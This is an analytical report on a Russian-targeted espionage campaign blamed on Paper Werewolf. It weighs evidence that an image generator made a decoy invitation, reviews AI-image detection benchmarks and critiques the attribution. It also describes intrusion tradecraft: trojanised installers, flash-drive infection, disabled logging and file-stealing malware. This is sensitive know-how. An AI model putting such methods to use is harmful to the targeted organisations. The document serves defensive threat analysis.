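An image generator doesn't type words. It draws letters the same way it draws leaves and feathers, as patterns that resemble those in its training pictures. Small errors that don't matter in a leaf can turn one letter into another. For example, an Л with an extra line and two feet is a Д. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that every letter of a text has to be right and reports that text remains the weakest point of nearly all the models evaluated.

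An image generator loses some information about spelling before it starts drawing. Its text encoder first turns the request into numbers that the image model can use. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) explains that most encoders split text into common chunks and replace each chunk with an identification number, which removes the information about its letters. *TextPixs* (2025) gives the example of the word OPEN, which a widely used encoder links to ideas such as "accessible" and "entrance". The image model therefore gets a good description of the word's meaning but little information about its spelling.

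The language models behind chatbots also work with chunks of text, but they output text, and the user's computer draws the letters in an ordinary font. A language model therefore can't produce a misshapen letter, such as an Л with feet. To produce the misspelling *праздиика*, it would have to generate an improbable series of chunks in place of a very common word. The 2022 study found that large enough models spell almost perfectly without processing single letters, while the smaller encoders in image generators lacked basic information about spelling.

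The faults therefore suggest that the hackers had an image generator draw the whole invitation, words included, as one picture and saved it as a PDF. If a chatbot had written the text and somebody had pasted it into a word processor, the eagle might still look odd, but the letters would be right. Checking the PDF could confirm this, because a reader can't select the words on a page that is a single picture unless someone has added a text layer. Fishbein doesn't mention whether the words can be selected.

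### Russian lettering and the tools of late 2025

The backdoor contacts the food-delivery domain, which was registered in September 2025, so the hackers probably bundled the backdoor with the invitation after that. They may have made the invitation itself earlier.

Image generators were improving quickly at the time. Google released Nano Banana in August 2025 and Nano Banana Pro in November, according to Raisinghani's *Nano Banana 2* (2026). Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, put the error rate for text at 56 percent for Nano Banana and 8 percent for Nano Banana Pro, according to Blockchain.News' *Nano Banana Pro AI Model Achieves 48% Boost in Text Rendering Accuracy* (2025). A Google spokesperson said the newer model is better at planning the placement and look of text before drawing the picture, according to The Star's *Google tackles AI's spelling problem in new image generation model*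 (2025).

The gap between tools was just as wide. *GenExam* (2025) tests image generators on exam questions from several subjects and grades the spelling in their pictures. For spelling in chemistry, Nano Banana Pro scored 1.97 out of 2, OpenAI's older GPT-Image-1 scored 1.66, and Qwen-Image, which anyone can download and run, scored 0.23.

The invitation's errors fit an older or freely downloadable model better than the best commercial model of December 2025. But they aren't enough to identify the tool, since even a top model sometimes makes mistakes. GDELT Project's *Addressing The Text Rendering & Translation Issues Of Our Nano Banana Pro Experiments* reports that the text was nearly flawless in most of its Nano Banana Pro images, but that a few had areas that were almost illegible.

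Russian may also have made the task harder. Few researchers have measured how well image generators draw Cyrillic, the alphabet Russian uses. *UltraText Bench* (2026) tests only English and Chinese, and *GlyphPrinter* (2026) tests seven languages, none of them Russian.

*MULTITEXTEDIT* (2026) includes Russian. The researchers translated the text on 300 posters into 11 other languages and had 12 image-editing systems change the wording. An AI judge, whose marks mostly agreed with those of native speakers, scored the results from 0 to 5. The systems averaged 2.98 in English and 2.44 in Russian. Russian scored 1.04 points lower than English for correct lettering, a bigger gap than for Chinese, Japanese or Korean, even though those scripts look far more complicated.

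These averages combine systems with very different scores. Across all 12 languages, Nano Banana 2 scored 4.79 for correct letters and GPT-image-1.5 scored 4.50, while no other system reached 3.7. Replacing a few words on a poster is also probably easier than composing a whole invitation.

The eagle's flaws may also come from a lack of Russian training material. *RusCode* (2025) tested how well image generators depict Russian culture, and two Russian models, YandexART 2 and Kandinsky 3.1, did best. A model trained mostly on pictures from elsewhere presumably had many examples of birds but fewer of Russian stamps.

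Today's tools would probably render text better. IMG.LY's *GenAI Benchmarks* gives at least ten of 26 models a perfect score for text accuracy, and Meow Apps (2026), in a comparison updated this December, calls text in images the clearest sign of the field's rapid progress. Neither appears to have tested Cyrillic. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026), OpenAI singled out Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali when it announced better non-Latin text in April 2026.

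*WeGenBench* (2026) found that Nano Banana 2 still struggled with text in complex layouts. Even so, a hacker who generated the same invitation now might well get correct letters and a passable eagle, leaving an analyst far fewer errors to notice.

### Could something else explain the faults?

A foreign author would explain the awkward phrase. That is a weaker explanation for the mixed-up letters, at least if the author was Ukrainian, because the Ukrainian alphabet also contains Д, Л, и and н. Someone unfamiliar with Cyrillic might confuse them when copying by hand, but people normally type the text of a PDF.

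Л and Д are next to each other on a standard Russian keyboard, so a typist could easily mistype one for the other. But Fishbein found the same swap several times, always in the same direction, and most word processors would have underlined the misspelled words in red. The keys for н and и are two rows apart, but the letters look alike. That similarity could lead a program that draws letters to mix them up, but would rarely cause a typing error.

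A bad scan explains the letters better. The hackers may have scanned a paper invitation and used text-recognition software to turn the picture into editable text. Such software also works from shapes and can confuse similar letters. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) compared text-recognition systems, and six of the seven in one of its tables did worse on Cyrillic than on the Latin alphabet. On its accuracy measure, the seven scored between 69.8 and 88.8 for Cyrillic.

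But text recognition doesn't redraw emblems. A poor scan of the real coat of arms would produce a blurred eagle, probably still with two heads, and the odd phrase would have to have been in the original invitation.

Crude image editing is a poor explanation for a similar reason. A forger who changed the date and place on a genuine invitation in Photoshop would have left the emblem alone and typed any new words in a normal font. Such editing also tends to leave sharp edges around the altered area, and Fishbein mentions none.

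A mix of human and AI work is harder to rule out. AI tools can also alter an existing document, or sharpen a small, blurry picture by adding detail that was never there. Either could distort both the letters and the eagle. The invitation's wording would then have come from a person, perhaps even from an invitation to a real concert. The unidiomatic phrase is slight evidence against a genuine original.

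Each explanation that doesn't involve AI covers only one or two of the four faults. Explaining them all would require something like a foreign author, a poor scan and a very bad artist on the same page. An image generator could produce all four in one attempt, so Fishbein's conclusion is convincing even though it is based on the page's appearance.

### The ministry letter

Fishbein's December report lists no such faults in the letter. It compares the letter's layout with an earlier fake's, but a shared template, if anything, suggests that somebody reused an old file, which doesn't require AI.

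The misspelling *Мипромторг* is in the names of the archive and of a file inside it. An image generator doesn't produce file names. A language model could have suggested one, but it would be unlikely to misspell the name of a well-known ministry. Leaving out a character is a common typing mistake, so the error suggests that a person typed the name, but it doesn't show who wrote the letter.

An image generator in 2025 would have had difficulty rendering three pages of official prose. If one had produced the letter, Fishbein would probably have found wrong characters throughout it. The lack of such errors makes an image generator unlikely, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot or a person wrote the text. The text could have come from an official, a hacker copying from an official, or a chatbot, which needn't have left any visible trace.

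Press accounts mostly kept to this distinction in their details. Vicens wrote of "suspected AI-generated decoy documents" but, like The Record, named only the invitation as apparently made by AI.

Intezer's later descriptions differ. In the abstract of an October 2026 talk, Fishbein describes "clear AI-generation artifacts" in the decoys that imitate the ministry. The examples are a distorted national emblem, swapped Cyrillic letters and unidiomatic phrasing, the same faults that the December report lists for the concert invitation. The abstract doesn't mention a concert.

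The abstract published by Recon goes further, describing both decoys as imitations of official ministry communications and reporting signs of AI in both. It also describes the swapped letters as Latin ones that resemble Cyrillic, but Д and Л are both Cyrillic.

The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look identical in most fonts, and only their character codes distinguish them. A drawn letter has no such code. If Intezer did find Latin look-alikes of Cyrillic letters, at least part of the document must be real text, and an image generator can't have drawn that part.

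Latin letters in Russian text also have ordinary causes. The Cyrillic "с" is on the same key as the Latin "c", so a typist who forgets to switch the keyboard's language can type the Latin letter without noticing. Some people use Latin look-alikes on purpose to get past filters that search for particular words.

The simplest explanation for the discrepancy is that the abstracts combine two documents in one description. Conference organizers ask for short summaries, and the list of faults matches the invitation almost item by item. The invitation may also have named the ministry as host, in which case both documents do imitate the ministry. Or Fishbein may have looked at the letter again, or found more decoys, and have evidence that wasn't in the December report. Both abstracts promise unpublished indicators, and the October one proposes using such mistakes to recognize the group.

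The slides or a recording of the October talk could resolve this, but neither appears to be public. For now, the December report deserves more weight because it shows the pages and identifies specific faults. Anyone who reads Russian can check its pictures of all three pages of the letter for a misshapen emblem or a wrong letter, but not for Latin letters that look like Cyrillic ones.

### How well people and software spot AI documents

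Fishbein looked for specific mistakes, a method that catches the worst AI documents but misses any without such mistakes. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) write in *TextFake* that people have real difficulty telling genuine text-heavy images from AI-generated ones, but they give no figure.

The test compared 17 software detection methods on 10,000 real images and 10,000 AI-generated ones. All the images contain a lot of text, in 28 languages including Russian, and they include screenshots, news pages and official papers. None of the methods was right more than 80 percent of the time. The table shows the best detector built for the purpose, three general AI models, and one older type of detector that looks for statistical traces in the pixels.

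| Method | Real images judged real | AI images judged AI |
|---|---|---|
| GAPL | 82.5% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 93.4% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.8% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 37.8% |
| DFFreq | 99.6% | 32.5% |

Most of these methods rarely label a real image as AI-generated, so that label is much more reliable than a label of "real". On these figures, about 98 percent of the images that Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled AI-generated were, but about a third of those it labeled real were fakes. A "real" result from such a model would therefore be only weak evidence that the ministry letter wasn't made by AI.

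Small changes to a file can make even these results much worse. When Zhang and colleagues compressed the images as JPEGs, as often happens when people save or share pictures, GAPL's accuracy fell from 79 to 57 percent, close to chance. DFFreq labeled every compressed image as real. An invitation saved as a PDF may have gone through the same kind of compression.

More accurate text also makes AI-generated images harder to detect. Of the four generators tested, Qwen-Image-2 made the most errors in names and numbers, and GPT-Image-2 made the fewest. The detector GAPL correctly classified 86.5 percent of the images from Qwen-Image-2 and 79.3 percent of those from GPT-Image-2.

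In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on fake documents and fake photographs made with the same AI generators. They set each detector to accept 95 percent of real images. DDA, the detector that caught the most fakes, caught 73 percent of the fake photographs but only 59 percent of the fake documents.

In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the same detector caught 12 percent of the fakes and accepted 94 percent of the real images. So a detector's score on one collection of documents is a poor predictor of its score on another. Fu and colleagues used only documents photographed with a camera, not PDFs made on a computer.

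Fishbein doesn't report using an AI detector on either document. This hardly matters for the invitation, because its coat of arms has the wrong bird on it, and a detector that is right four times out of five would add little to that evidence.

### What would settle it

Some image generators mark their output. Google puts an invisible watermark called SynthID in images from Nano Banana Pro, and the files can also carry a signed record of their origin. Finding such a watermark in the invitation would leave almost no doubt that it was made with AI, and would also identify the tool.

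A missing mark would prove much less, because someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer doesn't have to add one, and the record of a picture's origin can be lost when the picture is converted to a PDF. The poor spelling already makes it plausible that the attackers used a downloaded model.

The PDFs may contain other clues. A PDF usually records which program created it and when, though a careful forger can delete or falsify that. An analyst could also check whether the invitation is one large picture, and whether the letter contains real text with Latin characters mixed in. Fishbein published fingerprints of both documents, so researchers who have copies could confirm that they are examining the right files.

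AI companies may hold the best evidence. If the hackers used an online service, its operator could have a record of the request, the picture and the account. No company has reported finding one, and a model run on the hackers' own computer would have left no such record.

That may be the only kind of evidence that could show AI was involved in the letter. Chatbot text pasted into an old template looks the same as text a person typed, and the PDF would show only which program saved it.

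## Was Paper Werewolf behind the campaign?

Paper Werewolf was probably behind the campaign. Nobody has published a rival explanation, and in 2026 BI.ZONE blamed the group for other attacks with EchoGather. Fishbein gave three grounds for the attribution in December 2025: the servers, the way the hackers constructed the decoys, and the use of the WinRAR flaw. These grounds are weaker than the press coverage suggests.

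The evidence from the flaw and the comparison of decoys concerns only the archive with the ministry letter. The Excel add-in and the concert invitation are tied to Paper Werewolf through that archive, because all three delivered EchoGather, which nobody had described before. The two domains used for their control servers also moved to Russian addresses within about a day of each other, which suggests a single operator. Before that, the domains had shared a Cloudflare address for weeks, but this is weak evidence because Cloudflare puts many customers behind one address.

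The invitation is the document with clear signs of AI, so if it and the archive came from different hackers, Fishbein's evidence about Paper Werewolf would not show who used AI.

### How analysts tie an attack to a group

Analysts usually start with intrusions and look for a group later. Positive Technologies, for example, put the incidents it investigated in 2024 in one cluster because they were clearly similar. Some of the intruders' tools were already known from Goffee's attacks, so the company named the cluster Goffee.

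Galkin and Koloskova kept finding the same decryption routine in the malicious files, a heavily altered version of a simple, well-known method. Two programmers are unlikely to make the same odd changes independently, so the shared routine is good evidence that the files are linked, even though they had different functions.

Galkin and Koloskova also drew up what they call a network profile, a list of traits that recur in the group's domains and servers. The domains that delivered its malware mostly ended in .com or .org. The hackers usually registered them through Namecheap and pointed them to Russian IP addresses. The web addresses contained long strings of random English words, such as "inhibiting/cries/aerobe/merchantman/cheeseburgers".

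The two analysts used this profile to look for domains the group might use next. They marked the results as predictions because anybody can register a .com through Namecheap, so a domain that fits the profile may belong to someone else.

### The WinRAR flaw

In July 2025, the use of this flaw would have narrowed the list of suspects considerably, because it was still a zero-day and only two groups are known to have been using it that month. One was RomCom, a Russia-aligned group that sent fake résumés to companies in Europe and Canada. The other was apparently Paper Werewolf, which started a few days later, according to ESET, as reported in The Record's *Two groups exploit WinRAR flaws in separate cyber-espionage campaigns*. BI.ZONE had described the flaw without a catalogue number, so ESET and Fishbein inferred from the description that it was the same one.

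Strangely, a pro-Russian group and an apparently pro-Ukrainian one knew about the same undisclosed WinRAR flaw within days of each other. A common seller would explain this, since whoever offered a WinRAR exploit for $80,000 could have sold it to both. But BI.ZONE saw only the offer, and the post did not identify the flaw. The Record went further and wrote that the exploit was "reportedly sold".

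Once the fix was out and ESET and BI.ZONE had published their findings in August, other hackers no longer needed a seller, because they could learn how the flaw worked by reading the reports and comparing the old and new versions of the program. Google found several state-backed groups and criminal gangs using the flaw over the following months, according to SecurityWeek's *APTs, Cybercriminals Widely Exploiting WinRAR Vulnerability*.

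The flaw's value as evidence of who made the archive therefore depends on the archive's date, which Fishbein doesn't give. The evidence is strong if the hackers built the archive in July, but weak if they built it in October, as the date of the Excel add-in suggests. RAR files normally record when the files inside were last changed, which may help date the archive, although a forger can alter those records.

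A common clue does little to identify an attacker. As an example with invented numbers, suppose Paper Werewolf carried out 20 of 100 attacks on Russian companies and other groups carried out the other 80. Before analysts look at any clue, the chance that a given attack is Paper Werewolf's is 20 percent.

| Invented clue | Paper Werewolf attacks with it | Other attacks with it | Chance that an attack with it is Paper Werewolf's |
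|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw that many groups use | 16 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 16 of 48, or 33% |
| A server that few groups use | 16 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 16 of 18, or 89% |

Paper Werewolf leaves both clues equally often, so they differ as evidence only in how often other groups leave them. To judge how strongly the WinRAR flaw points to Paper Werewolf, an analyst would need to know how many of the other hackers attacking Russia in late 2025 were using it, and nobody has published that figure.

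### The ministry letters

Fishbein's comparison of decoys is based on BI.ZONE's report on the July and August 2025 attacks. The table compares those attacks with the archive Fishbein found.

| Date | Archive name | Documents | What ran on the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early July | minprom_04072025 | A ministry letter and a template for a request | An altered copy of Microsoft's XPS Viewer that let the hackers type commands |
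| 22 July | Запрос_Минпромторг_22.07 | A request from the Ministry of Industry and Trade | A loader that tried to fetch another program |
| 31 July and 1 August | DON_AVIA_TRANS_RU and DON_AVIA_TRANS_UZ | Business papers, including a company brief and answers to questions about cooperation | A nearly identical loader |
| Unknown, reported in December | Вх.письмо_Мипромторг | A ministry letter about prices | Scripts that started EchoGather |

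The first attack used an older WinRAR flaw that the developers had fixed in June. Its target was a maker of specialized equipment, which Galkin and Koloskova place in the military-industrial sector. The next two attacks used the zero-day. One of the August decoys was in Uzbek, presumably for the targets in Uzbekistan.

Fishbein compared the price letter with the 22 July letter, which asked subsidized companies to assess how a government resolution would affect their production capacity. Both letters have a red stamp on the left, followed by the ministry's details, a date and a request number. Both ask the reader to send information to an organization connected with the government.

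The two letters do resemble each other, but much of the resemblance may come from the ministry's own format. Official Russian letters commonly have the sender's details, the date and the number in a block at the upper left, so two unrelated forgers would produce the same layout if each started from a genuine letter. A shared oddity absent from real letters, such as a wrong font or a leftover sentence, would be better evidence, but Fishbein mentions none. Pictures of both letters are public, so somebody who handles the ministry's correspondence could check for one.

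Impersonating the ministry is also common. In January 2025, a group called Sticky Werewolf sent Russian research and production companies emails that appeared to come from the same ministry, according to Gurucul's *Facct discovers new attacks by pro-ukrainian cyber spies sticky werewolf* (2025). In autumn 2024, hackers sent military units and defense companies files disguised as letters from the leadership of the Ministry of Defense. www1.ru's *Hackers attack Russian military units, defense industry enterprises and military support foundations* (2024) lists four groups as the most active at that time, none of them Paper Werewolf.

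Groups can even use the same unusual cover story at the same time. BI.ZONE's *Unholy trinity* describes three clusters, including Paper Werewolf, that were all spreading malware in February 2026 through fake registration for Starlink satellite terminals or fake training software for drone pilots. BI.ZONE found no evidence of direct coordination between them.

#### Could another group have copied the letter?

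Another group could easily have copied the July decoys. BI.ZONE published pictures of them, and the same report included file fingerprints that the group could have used to look for the originals on VirusTotal. The group would then have needed to write a new text under the old heading.

The report also described the WinRAR flaw, so anyone who read it would have learned about both the letter and the flaw. Fishbein's two grounds are therefore not really separate. A copycat who left one clue would quite likely leave the other, so the second clue raises the probability less than it would in the invented example, where the two clues were unrelated.

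Hackers do imitate each other. *Threat actor impersonates FSB APT for months to target Russian orgs* (Cimpanu, 2025) describes how Core Werewolf attacked Russian organizations using the methods of Gamaredon, a group run by the FSB. A copycat might also have reused a letter because it looked useful, without wanting Paper Werewolf to take the blame.

The small differences between the two archives don't show that a different group was at work. The July archive contained a finished program, while the later one placed a short script on the computer to download the rest. BI.ZONE says Paper Werewolf keeps changing its tools, which would explain this difference. Only the later archive's name is missing a letter, but anyone can mistype a file name.

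Galkin and Koloskova also relied on a ministry letter, attributing the one from 22 July to Goffee because it resembled the letter from early July. But they had further evidence in the server addresses from the late July attacks, which closely matched the group's profile. These were .org domains with five levels of random English words, registered through Namecheap and using Russian hosting.

### The servers

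Fishbein's remaining piece of evidence is "shared infrastructure, such as the ruzede[.]com domain", which could be the strongest of the three. Only someone with access to a domain's account can point it at a new server, whereas many people can copy a letter. If Paper Werewolf had used ruzede[.]com in an earlier attack, there would be little doubt that it was behind this campaign.

Fishbein doesn't say which earlier attack that was. BI.ZONE's August report lists three domains and five server addresses, but not ruzede.com or any address Fishbein recorded for either domain. Galkin and Koloskova discuss several more of the group's domains, but not ruzede.com. No source from before December 2025 appears to connect ruzede.com with Paper Werewolf, although a security company could have recorded the connection in a private database.

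The domain partly fits the network profile. It ends in .com, moved to a Russian address in November, and has a web address made of a long chain of English words. But the chain has 13 levels, while the July ones had five, and its words, such as "blogs", "login", "token" and "whitelist", are website terms rather than random dictionary words. The food-delivery address has ten levels of Russian words in Latin letters, and its domain ends in .my, which isn't in the profile.

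The malware's timing is also similar, though Fishbein doesn't mention it. The loaders from late July and early August waited 331 and 330 seconds before trying their server again, and EchoGather's random pause averages 330 seconds. Five and a half minutes is a slightly odd interval, and the same programmer may have chosen it each time. It could also be a coincidence, since plenty of malware waits about five minutes.

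Intezer may well have better evidence than it published. Fishbein writes that the Russian address behind ruzede.com is linked to other malicious domains, but doesn't name them or say who used them. If Intezer published the links it found in old domain records, with their dates, others could check this claim, which may be the strongest ground for the attribution.

### BI.ZONE's later attributions

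In February 2026 BI.ZONE attributed attacks with EchoGather to Paper Werewolf, and it did so again for attacks in March and April. This is the best support so far for Fishbein's conclusion. It would be much stronger if BI.ZONE had reached the same conclusion independently, but the published reports don't show whether it did.

BI.ZONE may not have reached its attribution independently of Intezer. It uses Fishbein's name for the backdoor, so its analysts had presumably read the December report or something based on it. Neither of Fishbein's two domains is among BI.ZONE's indicators, and the February report gives no reason for attributing EchoGather to the group. If the analysts recognized the backdoor and adopted Intezer's conclusion, their agreement is not additional evidence for it.

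Fishbein, in turn, had relied on BI.ZONE's August report to compare the decoys. Two companies can cite each other's judgments without either adding new evidence.

In its spring report, BI.ZONE says it found EchoGather in the same period as custom implants for Mythic, a toolkit for controlling infected computers, and a way of starting malware through the Windows registry that Paper Werewolf had used before. This is weak independent evidence of a link between EchoGather and the group, because the files fall into two sets that contacted different domains. EchoGather and a new program for stealing files contacted domains such as ntpsum.online and ntptop.online. The Mythic implant and the files with the familiar registry method contacted zeccecard.com. BI.ZONE says it found some of these files while analyzing the group's servers, but it doesn't publish what links the two sets.

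The second set also shows the group's older habits more clearly. Both the July loaders and the downloader that used zeccecard.com put the victim's computer name and username into the web address they contacted. EchoGather sends those details in the body of its message instead. A skeptic could therefore accept that Paper Werewolf made the zeccecard files and still ask for proof that it made EchoGather.

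It is also unclear whether only one group uses EchoGather. One line in the February report's table of techniques lists a different cluster, Versatile Werewolf, as using it to collect usernames. Everywhere else, the report links that cluster to other tools, so the line is probably a mistake. If it is correct, the backdoor alone can't identify Paper Werewolf. According to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint, Fishbein also left open whether the hackers were working with another group.

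Even so, BI.ZONE's agreement deserves some weight. It has followed the group for years and has files from earlier attacks that Intezer may never have seen. In February, when three clusters were using similar stories against similar people, BI.ZONE distinguished between them instead of treating them as one. Because it makes those distinctions for paying customers, it has a reason to check a competitor's attribution before building on it.

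### AI mistakes as a group's signature

In the abstract of the October 2026 talk, Fishbein proposes another way to recognize the group, arguing that recurring AI mistakes are "a durable attribution signal" that lasts even when a group changes its malware or servers.

This makes some sense, because a group can rent a new server in an hour and replace a simple backdoor in weeks, but the person who makes its documents may keep the same tool and habits for longer. Mistakes can also recur because nobody in the group notices or cares. If fake documents from several Paper Werewolf campaigns had the same swapped letters and the same strange bird, and other groups' documents didn't, analysts would have a useful clue.

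So far the published evidence doesn't show that the mistakes recur. The December report describes them in one document, the concert invitation, and its comparison with the July letter covers only layout and subject. The abstract says Fishbein compares the mistakes with decoys from an earlier campaign, but doesn't give the result.

Even if the mistakes did recur, they might identify only the tool. An image generator that confuses Л with Д can do so for anyone who asks for Russian text. AI-written code has the same problem. BI.ZONE thinks another cluster, Versatile Werewolf, used AI for a script because the code had detailed comments and no attempt at concealment. It also suspects AI in one of Paper Werewolf's loaders because of the code's structure and style. An analyst who treated signs of AI as evidence of Paper Werewolf could easily have blamed that group for Versatile Werewolf's script.

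It is also odd to call these errors "durable" when software companies are working hard to remove them. Google's image generators became much better at spelling within about three months in 2025. A group might lose its signature just by updating its image generator, whereas hackers choose when to change their servers and malware.

The mistakes are easy to fake, too. Fishbein has published a list of them, and anyone who wants to frame Paper Werewolf can type a Д in place of an Л. Getting hold of EchoGather or one of the group's servers would be much harder. The real group can also use the list to avoid repeating its mistakes.

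The abstract is too short to show whether Fishbein answered any of this in the talk. One possible answer is that the signature is a combination of mistakes, wording and layout, which depends on the person giving the instructions as well as on the tool. To test this, researchers could collect fake documents from several groups that use the same image generator, remove other identifying details, and see whether analysts can sort the documents by group.

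They would need documents whose makers they already knew from other evidence. The concert invitation would be a poor choice because its only published links to Paper Werewolf are EchoGather and the servers.

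## Whom does Paper Werewolf work for?

Ukraine probably has more to gain than any other country from what Paper Werewolf does, and that is the best reason for calling the group pro-Ukrainian. No public evidence shows who its members are or whether a government gives them orders.

### The group's record up to 2025

Kaspersky first noticed the group in early 2022 and has seen it attack only organizations in Russia. From May 2022 until the summer of 2023, the hackers used an altered version of Owowa, a program that steals passwords when employees log in to their work email through a web page.

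By the second half of 2024 they also had tools for flash drives. One copied documents from drives that people plugged into an infected computer. Another infected the drive itself by hiding up to five recently opened documents and leaving shortcuts with the same names. Anyone who clicked a shortcut saw a document open while the malware started. People often use flash drives to carry files to computers that aren't connected to the internet, so these tools could in principle reach some of a company's best-protected machines, though Kaspersky doesn't report that they did.

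The copying tool looked for office documents, but also for engineering drawings, marked places on maps and data on the height of terrain. It even took .lrf files, which some DJI drones save as small previews of their videos. (Old Sony e-readers used the same ending for books.)

Galkin and Koloskova investigated intrusions by the group and describe what it did inside the networks. In July 2024, it installed a program on one company's Linux machines to hide its files, running programs and connections from administrators. At another company, in October, it again used a modified Owowa to collect passwords, and disabled some of the logging that might have recorded its activity. Late in the year, it got into another network with a compromised account, mapped the network and used a tool for looking inside backups. Most of the tools they describe were for Linux and similar systems, which companies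 often use for servers.

The group has also caused damage. The Record's *Researchers warn about ‘Goffee’ spilling onto Russian flash drives* reports that BI.ZONE knew of at least one case in which the group disrupted operations inside a victim's network. Positive Technologies later said several companies had to stop work temporarily. This is odd for spies, because causing damage is likely to get them noticed and thrown out.

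The group is more often patient. In the intrusion where F6 found infected Windows installation files, the earliest traces, on a file server, dated from long before the main attack. Antipov reports that F6 thinks the hackers may have realized that the network belonged to an industrial company and kept their access for later use.

The hackers also replaced 7-Zip and Git in the company's store of approved software with infected versions. Almost any employee might need 7-Zip to open archives, while Git is used mainly by programmers and IT staff. Both programs still worked normally, so employees who followed the rules and downloaded software only from the store infected their own computers.

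The group stole data from the Telegram messaging app, which let it read the work chats of the IT staff who were supposed to catch it. When administrators ran a script to improve the company's logging, the hackers copied its name and launch method to spread a new backdoor. If defenders removed one backdoor, the group soon came back with a changed version that the old detection rules missed.

According to F6, the group's targets since 2022 include government bodies and the defense industry, as well as education, tourism, construction and finance. The list doesn't show when the hackers first attacked a defense company, so it neither confirms nor refutes Shakirov's suggestion that they moved into that sector only recently.

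### The attacks of 2026

The group kept using EchoGather after the publicity in December 2025. In February 2026, BI.ZONE found it in a fake program for registering terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Starlink use is restricted in Russia, and the program supposedly added a user's terminal to a list of exceptions. The hackers distributed the program through their own Telegram channel.

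The program prompted the user for a passcode, 14022026, which looks like the date 14 February 2026. A user who entered it saw a spreadsheet that resembled a list of Starlink users, while EchoGather started in the background. The same channel also linked to a fake Telegram login page. BI.ZONE thinks the group probably uses the accounts it steals this way to approach other people, who are more likely to open a file from someone they know.

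In a parallel operation, the group offered a training simulator for drone pilots called BattleFlight. The installer showed a progress window and then an error message, by which time EchoGather was running. BI.ZONE's title describes the targets as "law enforcers", but someone in Russia who wants both Starlink access and drone training could equally be a soldier.

In March and April the group turned to industrial, financial and transport companies. Some received the fake Adobe update. Others received what looked like a flight school application form or official guidance on forecasting tax revenue, which is more likely to interest a finance department than an army unit.

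BI.ZONE also discovered PaperGrabber, a program the group built to steal files. Unlike EchoGather, it searches for files by itself. It collects documents of up to 25 megabytes from a computer, the company network and any flash drive someone plugs in. It also takes saved passwords, Telegram data and the private keys administrators use to log in to servers.

PaperGrabber has a separate routine for Yandex Browser, which is popular in Russia and stores passwords in its own way, so its programmers evidently expected to use the program on Russian computers. It skips folders for computer games, and its standard list of files again includes two formats for marked places on maps.

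Another new program, which gives the hackers control of a computer, can limit its activity to set hours on each day of the week. BI.ZONE doesn't explain why. The most likely reason is to keep the program's traffic within the victim's working day, when a few extra connections attract less attention.

### Three meanings of "pro-Ukrainian"

Vicens wrote that the group is "widely thought to be pro-Ukrainian" but didn't say who thinks so or why. The phrase can mean that the group's work benefits Ukraine, that its members sympathize with Ukraine, or that the Ukrainian state directs them. These don't always go together. A criminal could sell Russian secrets to Ukraine without caring who wins the war, and a volunteer who supports Ukraine could steal them without ever talking to a Ukrainian official.

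#### Does the work benefit Ukraine?

Paper Werewolf's targets are the best evidence of whom it works for. Nearly all are Russian. Many countries would like to know how Russia makes its weapons, but far fewer have an urgent use for the computers and Telegram accounts of people who train drone pilots or use Starlink terminals, and Ukraine is the obvious one. The group's interest in map files and terrain data also fits a customer fighting a ground war, although surveyors and builders keep such files too, and a group that stole everything it found would also take them.

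Kaspersky noticed the group in the year of the full-scale invasion, but security companies often discover a group some time after it starts work. The group may therefore have been active before the invasion, which weakens the apparent link between the two.

Paper Werewolf could still work for Ukraine even though BI.ZONE reported targets in Uzbekistan in the summer of 2025. The decoys there concerned an air transport business, and a company that helps move goods or parts to Russia would interest Ukraine. It might also interest a government that wants to know what is going on in Central Asia.

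The argument also has a gap, because stolen drawings help Ukraine only if somebody passes them on, and nobody has traced a file from a Paper Werewolf victim to a Ukrainian office. Disrupting a Russian factory would help Ukraine directly, but disruption is a small part of what the group is known to do.

#### Do its members sympathize with Ukraine?

The evidence for sympathy is much weaker, because the group doesn't appear to make public statements. By contrast, Hacking Cat, which has attacked Russian organizations since about February 2024, openly supports Ukraine. *Pro-Ukraine Hacking Cat group deploying new malware against Russian targets* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that it began by defacing websites and leaking data, and now also encrypts and destroys its victims' files. Activists need publicity, but spies lose their access if they attract attention, so Paper Werewolf's silence suggests that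 it is engaged in espionage. It doesn't indicate which side the group's members prefer.

In the fake Starlink program, the key that unlocks EchoGather comes from the English phrase "overconfidence is a killer", with digits in place of some letters. It may be a taunt, a warning to colleagues or a joke. It doesn't mention Ukraine, and programmers of any nationality write such things in English.

The awkward Russian in the concert invitation doesn't help identify whom the hackers work for either. If an image generator wrote it, the mistakes aren't evidence of the hackers' native language. And many Ukrainians speak Russian well enough to have noticed them.

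The add-in's first upload to VirusTotal came from Ukraine, which is another weak clue. The uploader could have been an attacker, a researcher or a target, although careful hackers avoid VirusTotal because it shares files with antivirus companies. The uploader also may not have been in Ukraine, because internet traffic can be routed through another country.

If the uploader was a Ukrainian target, the upload would be evidence against the label "pro-Ukrainian". The uploader was probably not a Ukrainian target, because no other published evidence suggests that the group attacks Ukrainians.

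#### Does the Ukrainian state direct them?

A state is a plausible employer for Paper Werewolf. The group has been active for more than four years, builds many of its own tools and can apparently leave a hacked network alone until it becomes useful. No account of its attacks describes a ransom demand, so ordinary crime is an unlikely motive. The group still needs funding, especially if it did buy its WinRAR exploit.

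But a private company under contract would behave much the same way, and a well-funded group of volunteers might too. The employer could also be a state other than Ukraine. Owowa may have come from a Chinese-speaking developer, according to The Record, though researchers have not publicly blamed China for these attacks. Hackers reuse each other's programs so often that a tool's origin is weak evidence of who is using it three years later.

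Kaspersky's 2025 report on the group, Galkin and Koloskova's study, BI.ZONE's reports on the 2026 attacks and the abstract of Fishbein's October talk don't name a sponsor. The omission is more significant in the Russian companies' work, because a Russian company with proof against Ukrainian intelligence would have little reason to withhold it. They may only be following common practice, since many security companies describe what hackers do and leave it to governments to say who employs them. Still, the omission suggests that the evidence inside victims' networks doesn't identify a sponsor.

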